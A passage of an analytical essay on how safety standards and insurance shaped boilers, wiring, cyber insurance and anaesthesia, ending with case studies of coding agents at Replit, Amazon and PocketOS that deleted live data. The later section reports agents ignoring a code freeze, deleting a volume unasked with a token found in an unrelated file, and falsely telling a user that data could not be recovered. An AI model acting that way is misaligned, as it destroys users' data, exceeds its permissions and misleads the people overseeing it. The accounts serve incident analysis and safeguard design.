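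An insurer could have demanded MFA years earlier. But if one had done so in 2017, when cyber insurance was very profitable, a client that found MFA a nuisance would have moved to a competitor that did not require it. The first insurer would have lost the premium, and the client would have been no safer. In *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance*, Woods argues that applicants and brokers sought out the underwriters with the lowest standards and prices, which kept better-informed insurers from using what they knew. By 2021 most of the competitors had lost money too, so a client that refused MFA could no longer count on finding another insurer. Clients still wanted cover, and US premiums came to $4.6 billion that year, more than double the 2019 figure, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Toolkit* (2023).

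Trout and colleagues think reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, should have pressed for minimum requirements sooner, which might have spread MFA earlier and lessened the surge in ransomware. Reinsurers were well placed to do this because they deal with many competing insurers. But before 2018 the main cost was litigation over stolen data, and some insurers had found that calling a lawyer early reduced it most. A reinsurer would have had to foresee the rise of ransomware to know that MFA was worth a dispute with clients.

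### Which precautions reduce claims

The insurers who changed their requirements in 2020 lacked good evidence. One told researchers that its new approach to ransomware came "from my understanding and not from real data". Romanosky said in the 2022 talk that insurers still did not know which precautions reduced risk most, and proposed that they match clients' applications with their later claims. An insurer could then compare claims from similar firms with and without MFA. The comparison would need care, because a firm that uses MFA probably also patches its software and trains its staff.

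In 2021, 24 years after AIG's first cyber policy, major insurers set up CyberAcuView, which pools their data and gives members its analysis. This helps members set prices and choose requirements, but a committee writing a public standard also needs to see such results. Hartford Steam Boiler's counts of defects, by contrast, appeared in Scientific American, where any boilermaker could read them.

The public evidence is suggestive at best. One technology-based insurer scanned its clients' networks from outside, warned those with openings that ransomware gangs were using, and had 65 percent fewer ransomware claims between April and September 2020. The drop is more impressive because ransomware was spreading at the time, but the figure covers one company over a few months, with no comparison group. Another insurer found that clients using Google Workspace, an online office suite, had the fewest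 incidents. The product may be safer, or the firms that choose it may have simpler systems to protect.

The better loss ratios of 2022 do not settle the matter either. If an insurer pays $70 in claims for every $100 of premium and then raises its prices by 40 percent, its loss ratio falls from 70 to 50 percent even if there are just as many attacks. Woods and Wolff add that the war in Ukraine may have disrupted the ransomware gangs.

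Insurers have at least found cheaper ways to inspect. A scan needs little more than the client's internet address, and some insurers have agreements with cloud companies that can report directly whether a client has turned on multi-factor authentication. These reports can arrive throughout the year, and the client can't embellish them as it could a questionnaire. Many insurers still use questionnaires, possibly because a false written answer helps them dispute a claim.

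### How much of the loss insurers carry

Trout and colleagues, citing the reinsurer Munich Re, put worldwide cyber premiums at about $16 billion a year. They say half of that is passed on to reinsurers, which several sources support, including Woods and Wolff, who took the figure from an estimate for 2020 by another reinsurer, Swiss Re. Trout and colleagues also say that among insured firms, insurance covers 28 percent of the loss in the average breach. That figure deserves the most caution because it comes from an article in the trade magazine Risk & Insurance.

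If these averages are roughly right, they help to explain why insurers did so little to prevent losses. Suppose a precaution would cut a client's expected losses by $100,000 a year. The client would keep $72,000 of the saving and the insurer $28,000. In 2017 nearly all cyber reinsurance split premiums and losses in a fixed proportion, so a reinsurer with a half share would take $14,000 of the insurer's part. An insurer that paid for an inspection would therefore get back about a seventh of what the inspection saved. The client has a much stronger reason to take the precaution, if it knows the precaution works.

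Trout and colleagues also compare the premiums with total cyber losses in the tens of trillions of dollars, and cite estimates that insurance covers between 1 and 10 percent of all losses. These figures can't both be true of the same year, because even if insurers paid out the whole $16 billion in premiums, that would be 0.16 percent of $10 trillion. The lower estimates of total losses are more believable, but on any of the estimates, most losses fall on firms that have no insurance or are losses that firms' policies don't cover.

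Insurers pass on so much of this business because one attack can hit many clients at once. After the NotPetya malware spread through companies in many countries in 2017, one insurer refused a claim under a property policy on the grounds that the attack was an act of war. At the time, property policies commonly neither explicitly covered nor explicitly excluded computer attacks. Insurers have since moved to exclude attacks from ordinary policies and sell separate cover for them, and they now face a similar choice about losses caused by AI agents.

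### The payment card standard

The card companies had a stronger hold over firms than insurers did. Their Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council writes PCI DSS, a detailed standard for handling card data. A shop that wants to accept cards must agree to follow the standard and confirm its compliance every year, and it faces fines if it loses card data while out of compliance. A firm that dislikes an insurer's conditions can find another insurer or go uninsured, but few shops can do without card payments. The card companies also avoided the race to the lowest standard, because they wrote the rules jointly and no provider offered an easier version.

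Almost all the insurers' questionnaires in Romanosky and colleagues' sample referred to PCI DSS or to privacy laws. The questions about card data were unusually specific. One was whether the client encrypted account details from the moment a customer swiped a card. At least one policy covered the fines for breaking PCI DSS, which weakened the penalty.

It is harder to say how much the standard improved security. After nearly every well-known theft of card data, investigators concluded that the victim had not been compliant. Woods and Moore argue that this has discouraged firms from spending on compliance, because firms expect an investigator to find some fault whatever they do. The same findings could also mean that compliance works and only careless firms get robbed. To decide between these explanations, someone would have to examine, just as strictly, firms that had not suffered a theft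 and count how many passed.

### Legal defences and the courts

Some states have offered firms legal protection in return for better security. Ohio passed its Data Protection Act in 2018, and Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021. Ohio's law gives a firm sued over a data breach an *affirmative defence*, which lets it defeat a claim that it was careless by proving that it followed a recognised security framework, even if the breach harmed the person suing. No firm has to adopt a framework, and one that does not is no worse off than before the law.

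Such a defence appeals most to firms that fear being sued. Romanosky put the median cost of a data breach to a firm at only $200,000 and noted that consumers often lose nothing. For many firms, the defence may therefore be worth less than the security programme it requires. Trout and colleagues also warn that a legislature can lock in a standard that is out of date or has little to do with risk, a particular danger when attackers change their methods every year.

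Elsewhere a court has to decide what counted as reasonable security. Trout and colleagues report that American courts turn to NIST's free framework rather than ISO 27001, which makes practical sense. A plaintiff's lawyer can quote the framework at length and hand the jury a copy, whereas ISO sells its standards. A defendant would also find it awkward to argue that it could not have known about advice its own government had published for free.

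ISO 27001 sets requirements that an outside auditor can check, and a firm that meets them gets a certificate. NIST's framework is guidance that a firm applies to itself, so a customer or insurer has no certificate to rely on. A firm that wants to satisfy its customers, its insurer, the card companies and a future jury may have to work from four different documents. By contrast, an electrician in 1900 could follow one code to satisfy the insurer and, in many cities, the public inspector.

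## Which conditions separated the quick successes from the slow cases

Electricians had a common national code 16 years after New York's insurers adopted their first rules. Hoverboard makers had a standard about a year after the first wave of fires. Owners of factory boilers waited more than half a century for one, and no rule yet requires table saws to detect contact with a finger.

| Case | First serious incidents | Common standard | Legal force |
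|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | By 1830 | 1852, written by Congress | 1852 |
| Factory boilers | By 1857 | 1915 | 1917 in California |
| Electrical wiring | About 1881 | 1897 | City by city from the 1890s, now all 50 states |
| Hair dryers | By 1980 | 1985, extended in 1991 | 2011 |
| Hoverboards | 2015 | 2016 | No mandatory federal standard |
| Electric bikes | By 2019 | 2020 | 2023 in New York City |
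| Table saws | Before 1999 | None that requires blade-stopping | CPSC dropped its proposal in 2025 |
| Computer security | By 1997 | None, though many insurers required MFA by about 2021 | Partial, such as Ohio's legal defence of 2018 |

The dates of the first incidents are the least reliable. Most are from when somebody began to count or investigate, and people had been hurt before that, so the true delays are longer.

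### Nine conditions

The cases suggest nine conditions that help a common standard emerge and become established. Each condition needs a test that someone could apply without knowing how the case turned out.

1. Losses are frequent, visible and traceable. An outsider can count them and name the technical cause of most.
2. A known remedy fits into a rule that an inspector can check. Two competent inspectors would reach the same verdict on the same product or installation.
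3. Whoever pays for the losses can inspect the risk and refuse to cover it.
4. Firms or insurers pool their loss records, so that the people writing a rule can learn from more than one firm's accidents.
5. Makers prefer one rule to many. They already face conflicting requirements and ask for a single one.
6. A body that makers, users and insurers trust writes the rule. Each group takes part, or at least accepts the result.
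7. The law can adopt the text. Some authority has the power to make it binding, and the wording is precise enough to enforce.
8. The technology changes more slowly than the rules. The main hazards in one edition are still the main hazards when the next appears.
9. Losses are mostly independent. A single defect or attack can't strike a large share of policyholders at once.

The next table applies these tests to factory boilers in 1915, wiring in 1897, hoverboards in 2016, table saws in 2017 and cyber insurance in 2019, just before the ransomware losses.

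| Condition | Boilers | Wiring | Hoverboards | Table saws | Cyber insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses visible and traceable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Remedy an inspector can check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Payer can inspect and refuse | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Pooled loss records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makers want one rule | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
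| Trusted body writes it | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Law can adopt the text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Technology slower than rules | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independent losses | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Boilers are rated only "partly" on the payer condition because insurers covered property, while workers suffered most of the injuries. Hoverboards had no rival standards, so we don't know whether their makers would have preferred one rule to several.

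### Where the list fails

Table saws meet six of the conditions in full and hoverboards only five, yet hoverboards got their standard within a year. Good injury data, a measurable remedy and an agency with the power to act were not enough to get table saws a standard quickly. No retailer or insurer insisted on the blade-stopping device, and the established makers did not want the rule.

The hoverboard safety standard succeeded even though no insurer was inspecting the boards. Large retailers filled that role, as card companies did for shops, so the condition about insurers is too narrow. In these cases it mattered more whether a firm that ignored the rule could take its business elsewhere, which cyber insurers' clients could do but hoverboard exporters mostly could not.

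The boiler case shows that the order of events also matters. By 1889 the United States had an insurer that counted explosions and a written specification that boilermakers had endorsed, but the national code took another 26 years. In that time, Massachusetts and other states wrote conflicting rules, which were expensive but gave makers a reason to want a single code. Wiring also went through a stage of conflicting rules.

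Correlated losses work against a common standard by making insurers cautious about offering cover, but they also had a benefit. Ransomware struck most of the large cyber insurers at about the same time, so the insurers could raise their requirements together.

The list can't support a precise ranking, because nine yes-or-no conditions can combine in 512 ways and the table contains only five cases. The conditions also come from those same five cases, so a good fit proves little.

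### Remembered successes and voluntary codes

Boiler and wiring codes are the easiest private safety codes to find because they survived. A trade whose code was ignored leaves few records and no lasting institution. If many such trades also pooled their records and had a trusted committee, those conditions would explain much less than they seem to. Table saws are the only clear failure in the table to meet most of the conditions, and that one case shows that six of them together don't guarantee a rule.

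Voluntary codes sometimes worked before any law required compliance, as with hair dryers and apparently hoverboards. They worked less well for wiring, where installers widely ignored the insurers' rules, and for boilers, whose owners could decline inspection.

The successes were mostly rules for building a product, which a laboratory can test before it goes on sale. Results were weaker where safety depended on thousands of owners and installers taking care on their own premises. The best evidence on the effect of making safety rules compulsory comes from river steamboats, where explosions were already declining and the 1852 law seems to have reduced them below that trend.

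Ross Cheit's *Setting Safety Standards* (1990) compared private and federal standards for the same hazards, including grain elevators and wood stoves, to try to avoid the bias toward famous codes. Cheit found that the private standards were not uniformly lax. Private bodies tended to start earlier and keep revising, while agencies tended to step in late, after a disaster, and make one large correction. Hair dryers fit this pattern, and the table saw rule loosely fits it, since CPSC spent 14 years on a single attempt.

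JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy's *Engineering Rules* (2019) traces private standard-setting back to engineers of the 1880s, who believed that a committee could find the best technical answer if it balanced producers, users and independent experts and worked toward consensus. ASME and the electrical conference chose their members in much the same way. Formal balance did not guarantee fair decisions, as the Hydrolevel case showed, but it helps explain why makers accepted rules that an insurer alone could not have imposed.

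### Do insurers reduce harm?

Insurers wrote or promoted several of these codes, but scholars disagree about how often insurance makes people safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue think it often does, partly because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, the Cato Institute's condensed version of their article, adds that an agency must either require a precaution or not, whereas an insurer can charge more to customers who go without it. Customers who can install it cheaply will do so, and the rest will pay the higher premium.

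The example of car theft shows how an insurer can reduce losses more than its customers would alone. A hidden transmitter helps police recover a stolen car and deters thieves from stealing others. The car's owner has no reason to pay for that wider benefit, but an insurer that covers many of the other cars does. Insurers often took 20 percent off the premium for a transmitter.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors, reply that most of what insurers do only limits damage that insurance causes. Suppose an uninsured factory has 10 accidents a year. Once insured, it grows careless and has 14, and then the insurer's inspections bring the number down to 11. The insurer can say that it prevented three accidents, but the factory still has one more than it would have had without insurance. Showing that insurance reduces harm requires comparing insured firms with uninsured ones, or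 with the same firms before they were insured.

Competition can discourage insurers from spending money on their clients' safety, according to an argument that Trout takes from Abraham and Schwarcz. If one insurer pays engineers to make a client safer, a rival that paid nothing can offer that client a lower premium and profit from the first insurer's spending.

The evidence Trout collects is mixed. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with and became 30 percent safer still. Another study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Insurance against routine pollution seems to have had little benefit and may have increased pollution, while insurance against large oil spills and leaks from storage tanks seems to have reduced both. Trout's explanation is that an insurer can wait and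 learn from small claims but can't afford to learn from a catastrophe.

Compulsory insurance also helps when a firm could not pay for the harm it causes. The owners of many early steamboats had too little money to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. A premium based on the boiler's condition makes such owners pay for part of the risk in advance. If insurance is voluntary, they are among the least likely to buy it.

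In the 1910s American states began to pass workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits the insurers' inspectors and engineers with much of the 50 percent fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Machinery, unions and the mix of jobs also changed in those years, so the fall is weak evidence of how much the insurers contributed. Ben-Shahar and Logue report better, direct evidence that premiums that rise with a firm's own past claims improved safety, especially at larger firms. The boiler code spread in the same decade as the compensation laws, which may have helped it by making employers pay for injuries whose costs workers had previously borne.

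Computer security is the sceptics' best recent case. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, recall that the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in 2012 to help the cyber insurance market grow, hoping that insurers would spread good security. Most insurers instead set prices by a client's revenue and industry, so improving security did not lower a client's premium. In 2022 the government stopped waiting for insurers to collect data on incidents, and a new law provided for operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents to the government.

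Trout replies that crude prices still do some good, because a premium that rises with the size of a business makes expansion more expensive and so discourages firms from taking on too much risk. That is true, but such a premium gives a firm no reason to fix a weak password system. Trout's stronger point is that insurers now scan clients' networks throughout the year and have agreed on a few required precautions.

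Trout and the sceptics agree that after a cyberattack, an insurer's lawyers sometimes keep the investigators' findings from the client so that no written evidence of negligence exists. This reduces the client's liability but weakens pooled records, because others can't learn how the attack worked. Trout thinks only disclosure laws and clearer liability can end this practice.

They also agree that some kinds of insurer do better than others. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, have a direct interest in preventing losses, and nearly all the best-known successes involve them. Even sceptics accept that insurers specialising in one industry can be effective. The Factory Mutuals, which surveyed electrical fires in New England, belonged to the mill owners they insured, and Hartford specialised in boilers. The early successes are therefore weaker evidence of what a general insurer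 with many competitors would do.

Competition law may limit cooperation among the other insurers, as Woods and Moore suspected in the case of cyber insurers. In the United States, however, Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much federal antitrust law unless they organise a boycott. American insurers may therefore have more room to agree on a standard than Woods and Moore suggest, but jointly refusing to cover firms that ignore it would be riskier because it could count as a boycott.

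Insurers' interest in safety also lasts only as long as they bear the losses. According to *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026), American home insurers have given discounts for stronger houses and lobbied for better building codes while shifting more of the climate risk to homeowners and the public. As they shift this risk, they have less to gain from stronger houses.

The sceptics are probably right about ordinary insurance in a competitive market, where insurers see little of what their clients do and clients can leave. Ben-Shahar and Logue's account fits specialised insurers and mutuals much better, particularly for large losses that harm outsiders.

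### The anaesthesia closed claims project

The American Society of Anesthesiologists provides a useful test of pooled records. In the mid-1980s it began collecting malpractice claims that insurers had closed. Reviewers record how each patient was harmed and leave out anything that would identify the claim. By 2005 they had reviewed more than 6,894 claims and were adding about 300 a year, according to AORN (2005), an association of operating-room nurses. Sixteen insurers were contributing by 2017.

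Many patients in the early claims had not received enough oxygen. A pulse oximeter, a small clip usually worn on a finger, can reveal this problem by measuring the oxygen in the blood. Claims for breathing problems later fell, and AORN credits the project with saving thousands of lives. Trout and colleagues present it as proof that pooled claims can improve safety and make insurance easier to get.

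Anaesthetists often say that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 operations to 1 in 100,000, but other estimates differ widely. AORN gives 1 in 5,000 for the 1980s and 1 in 200,000 to 300,000 for 2005, a 40- to 60-fold drop. *Pediatric Anesthesia Specialty Societies and Multi-Institutional Collaborations* gives a roughly fivefold drop over 50 years, from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 13,000.

Death rates from anaesthesia may not have fallen much in recent decades. *Anesthesia safety*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, summarises a review by the anaesthetist R. S. Lagasse, who found that the rates had stayed fairly stable and that there was insufficient evidence of a large decline. In two hospital networks between 1992 and 1999, errors by anaesthetists contributed to 14 deaths in 184,472 anaesthetics, or about 1 in 13,000.

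Much of the disagreement is about which deaths to count. Some studies include every death to which an anaesthetist's error contributed. Others include only deaths for which anaesthesia was solely to blame, and one study with one of the lowest rates also excluded patients who were already seriously ill. Someone who compares an early figure from the first kind of study with a late one from the second will find a large improvement even if nothing has changed.

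The project's records can't settle the question. In 1999 they covered 14,500 of the country's 23,000 anaesthetists, but OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Closed Claims Brain Injury* points out that nobody knew how many anaesthetics those doctors had given. Many injured patients never sue, and some who sue have little or no injury. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Has Anesthesia Mortality Been Decreased?* criticises a Massachusetts study for treating malpractice claims as a count of deaths.

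The claims show a change in what went wrong. APSF (2001) reports that insurers paid on 64 percent of claims from the 1970s and 45 percent of those from the 1990s, and attributes the drop to less serious injuries. That is plausible, but the share could also have fallen because different patients chose to sue.

There were also other pressures to make anaesthesia safer. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* mentions research on anaesthesia safety in the late 1970s, an alarming television documentary in 1982 and expensive malpractice insurance, which prompted hospitals linked to Harvard to draw up guidelines that the article dates to 1983. Anaesthetists were therefore already looking for better monitoring before the project had much to report.

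Even the oximeter's effect on deaths is uncertain. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of randomised trials in which oximeters cut episodes of low oxygen by 33 to 67 percent but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. The trials were far too small to detect an effect on deaths. If 1 patient in 10,000 dies and the device halves that risk, a trial would need about 470,000 patients in each group for an 80 percent chance of finding the difference. The device very probably saves lives, because low oxygen can kill, but nobody has measured how many.

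The project can reasonably be credited with showing anaesthetists how their patients were being injured and with strengthening the case for monitors that some hospitals already wanted, but not with a tenfold fall in deaths. A committee can choose a precaution from accident records alone, as the boiler and wiring committees did. To find out whether the precaution worked, the project would also have needed a count of all anaesthetics, including the great majority in which nothing went wrong.

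## Coding agents that deleted live data, and the practices that followed

Programmers were among the first to use AI agents for work, and several of those agents have deleted data that a business was using. Three cases between July 2025 and April 2026 are documented well enough to trace. In each, the agent used access that someone had given it or left within its reach, unlike the agents that broke into outside systems during tests.

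Software firms usually keep at least two copies of a system. Programmers try out changes in a *development* or *staging* copy, where a mistake should do no harm. Customers use the *production* copy, which all three accidents affected.

### Replit, July 2025

On Replit, people describe the app they want and an agent writes it, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, an investor who heads SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app this way. According to SaaStr, he declared a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to leave the code alone. The agent still ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

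The commands ran on live data because Replit apps then used a single database for both development and production, which Lemkin had not realised. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent, and nothing in Replit's system could enforce it.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. Fortune reports that he recovered it himself. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known how often AI systems make false statements.

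Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the two databases automatically, make restoring data easier and build a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as already in beta testing. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

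Replit has since added more safeguards. According to its current documentation, the agent can read a copy of the production data but can't modify it. When a user publishes a new version of an app, Replit flags any database change that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. An agent can still cause a loss by dropping a column in development, but only if the user then approves the change without noticing. The user can then use Replit's *Data recovery* to return the production database to an earlier point, up to seven days back on one of the cheaper plans.

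Replit took longer to fix older apps. Copying an app used to leave the copy connected to the original's database, and Replit did not shut down these shared databases until June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

### Amazon and Kiro, December 2025

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". GeekWire covers both the report and Amazon's response.

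Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which a person or program acts). The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The company argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand.

Both accounts can be true. A role with too many permissions explains why the agent was able to delete the environment, and the Financial Times's sources explain how it came to do so. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, a remedy that fits both accounts.

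The newspaper also reported a second outage, a claim Amazon called "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, not in AWS. The dispute was therefore about which part of the company had the outage, and outsiders still know almost nothing about what went wrong.

A similar argument followed in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in a week, one of them lasting six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for an internal meeting. The first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but that reference had been removed from the second. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note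 also mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were not fully established.

Amazon said that only one of the failures involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied a press report, repeated in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. By Amazon's account, a person made the mistake, so the March failures are poor evidence about agents that act on their own, though they do suggest how hard it is for outsiders to learn the cause of a failure inside a large company.

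### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. The deletion took a single command and nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database.

The founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, before he had his data back. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* after the recovery. The two first-hand accounts agree on the command the agent sent, but not on whether Crane could have limited the agent's access or on what happened to the backups.

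While working in the staging environment, the agent found a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a cloud storage disk, which nobody had asked it to do. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested, but an instruction works only if the model follows it. A block on such commands until a person approved them would have stopped the deletion. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails of this kind.

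To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Confining the agent to the files it needed could have kept the token out of reach, and so could keeping credentials in a protected store instead of an ordinary file.

Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. He complains that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab replies that customers could restrict one to a single project or environment, but admits that this option was not obvious when creating a token. The missing precaution was least privilege, though Railway's restrictions might not have been enough, because they limit where a token works rather than what it can do. If the token had to manage the live service's web addresses, one restricted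 to production might still have been able to delete the production disk. A token that could only change addresses would have been safe.

Railway's API then deleted the disk immediately, although a customer who deleted it on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Crane wants companies to require confirmation in a way the agent can't complete itself, such as by text message. An automatic "are you sure?" wouldn't be enough, because an agent can answer it as easily as it sent the first command. A delay doesn't require anyone to judge the request in advance. Somebody only has to notice the loss in time, and Crane was already contacting Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

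Finally, wiping the volume also deleted its backups, as Railway had warned in its documentation. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. A recent backup in a separate account that the token could not access would have limited the damage to a few hours' work.

Crane restored the old copy. On Saturday morning customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

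Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database in full. The company keeps separate backups offsite in case of fires and hardware failures, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* credits Railway's chief executive with helping to restore the data within an hour. That hour must have come more than a day after the deletion, since Crane still had no answer from Railway when he wrote his post.

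Railway then gave deletions made by programs the same 48-hour delay as deletions on its website. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the choice of token clearer. It now steers agents toward a connection that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's computer. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" on this connection because the connection offers only a fixed set of tools. But the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by finding an old token, and another agent could do the same wherever an old token remains. Neither Railway's account nor the public database entry on the incident mentions any change at Cursor.

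### The precautions the companies chose

The three companies that described their remedies had different products and different accidents, but their precautions overlap.

| Precaution | Replit | Amazon | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test and live systems | Added after the incident | Not stated | Already available |
| Least privilege | Agent can only read live data | Not stated, though the company blamed a misconfigured role | Restricted tokens already available, clearer choice promised |
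| Approval of risky changes | User approves database changes when publishing | Peer review for production access | Railway's own agent holds destructive changes for review |
| Recovery after a deletion | Easier restoration of earlier versions | Not stated | 48-hour delay, including for backups |
| Logs | Restore points include the agent's conversation | Not stated | Not stated |

A fourth accident points to the same list. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it erased years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for letting the agent both plan and carry out the changes, which removed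 the checks that would have caught the error.

The precautions in the table are older than agents. Programmers had long separated test systems from live ones and kept independent backups, and Amazon is right that a misconfigured role is dangerous no matter who uses it. But agents changed how much a company can assume about whoever sends a command. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's interface carried out any command from a caller with a valid token, and that scripts had always relied on this. A script repeats commands that somebody has written and usually tested, whereas an agent can compose a new command and send it to a live system seconds later, before any person has seen it.

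Some of the newer practices follow from this, including Replit's planning mode and giving an agent a read-only copy of live data. Another is to stop counting written instructions as a safeguard. Lemkin's eleven warnings and PocketOS's rules both failed, and Crane concludes that the limits have to be in the tokens and in the systems that receive the commands. Companies that make tools for programmers have begun to act on the same idea. Madden (2026) announces in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that Prisma, which makes database software, has removed the command that resets a database because agents kept wiping live data. Like the hair dryer's plug, the change protects users who never read a warning.

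These companies moved much faster than the boilermakers. Replit announced its changes in three days, and Railway changed its deletion rule within about a week. But each company changed only its own product. Replit began separating its databases in July 2025. Nine months later PocketOS, which ran on another company's servers, lost its data through a task that should have stayed in staging. SaaStr called for industry-wide security standards after its own accident.

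### How many firms follow them

There is little evidence on how widely deployers have adopted these precautions. Trout and colleagues cite a Deloitte survey, published in January 2026, in which only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. In another survey they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. The surveys put different questions to different groups, but the gap suggests that some underwriters are too optimistic.

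Even the lower figure may make the firms look better than they are, because they assessed themselves. A company can have a governance committee and a written policy and still leave an unrestricted token in a file. It would be more useful to survey firms on whether an agent can write to the live database, who has to approve a deletion, and when they last restored a backup, but nobody appears to have published such a survey.

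People probably give up approving an agent's actions sooner than any other precaution, because it takes time every day. Claude Code can ask before it acts, but Nolan reports that some programmers prefer to let it run, partly to save time. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people relied on AI so much that they had stopped reviewing code altogether. Review is also tiring. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30 percent of senior engineers said that correcting AI output used up most of the time it had saved them. A restricted token or a 48-hour delay doesn't require this effort and still works when people are rushed.

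### What goes into the public databases

Two public collections record incidents like these. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and press coverage. The OECD's monitor collects news stories automatically and uses AI to summarise and classify them. The OECD notes that the results do not represent its official views.

The AI Incident Database's entry on PocketOS, *Incident 1469*, gives the correct date and mentions the recovery. It links to Crane's post and lists three press reports, but the reports drew on that post, so most of the story comes from a single source. The database also lists similar incidents, which it finds by comparing text. For PocketOS it lists a security robot that fell into a fountain, a theft of cryptocurrency in 2016 and a badly balanced computer game, but not the Replit case, which is in the same database as Incident 1152. Hartford's inspectors sorted boiler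 defects by type, so a boilermaker could see that corrosion was common, but someone who wanted to know how many deletions involved an unrestricted token would have to read the database's entries one by one.

The summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* has more serious problems. It reports significant data loss without mentioning the recovery, and it lists the case under real estate, probably because PocketOS serves rental businesses. It also describes a 30-hour outage, but 30 hours was how long Crane had been waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup.

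The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) counts at least two AWS outages linked to Kiro, although Amazon acknowledges only one. It calls the agent's changes unauthorised, whereas the Financial Times's sources said that engineers had allowed them. It notes Amazon's explanation of user error but treats the agent's autonomy as central. That may be the better reading, but an automatic summary of news stories can't settle the question. A researcher who used these entries as data would get both the number of outages and the size of the loss wrong.

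Agents' descriptions of their own behaviour are another weak source. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it replied that it had guessed the command would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. Press coverage emphasised this "confession", as it had the Replit agent's statement that it panicked. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true, and the Replit agent had just been wrong about something as simple as whether a backup existed. The guess about staging fits the facts, but the reliable evidence is the command itself, which Crane and Railway both published.

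The databases also depend on someone having a reason to disclose an incident. Lemkin and Crane were founders who posted about their own losses, and Crane was angry with his suppliers. The Kiro outage became public through leaks. A large firm that quietly restores its data has good reason not to report the incident, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the number of failures inside companies is unknown.

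Near misses could show which checks work, but they are even less likely to appear in incident databases. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells software for reviewing code, told Nolan about AI-written code that looked valid but would have taken down the company's production database. The code never went live, so there was no outage for the press to report.

### Incidents compared with use

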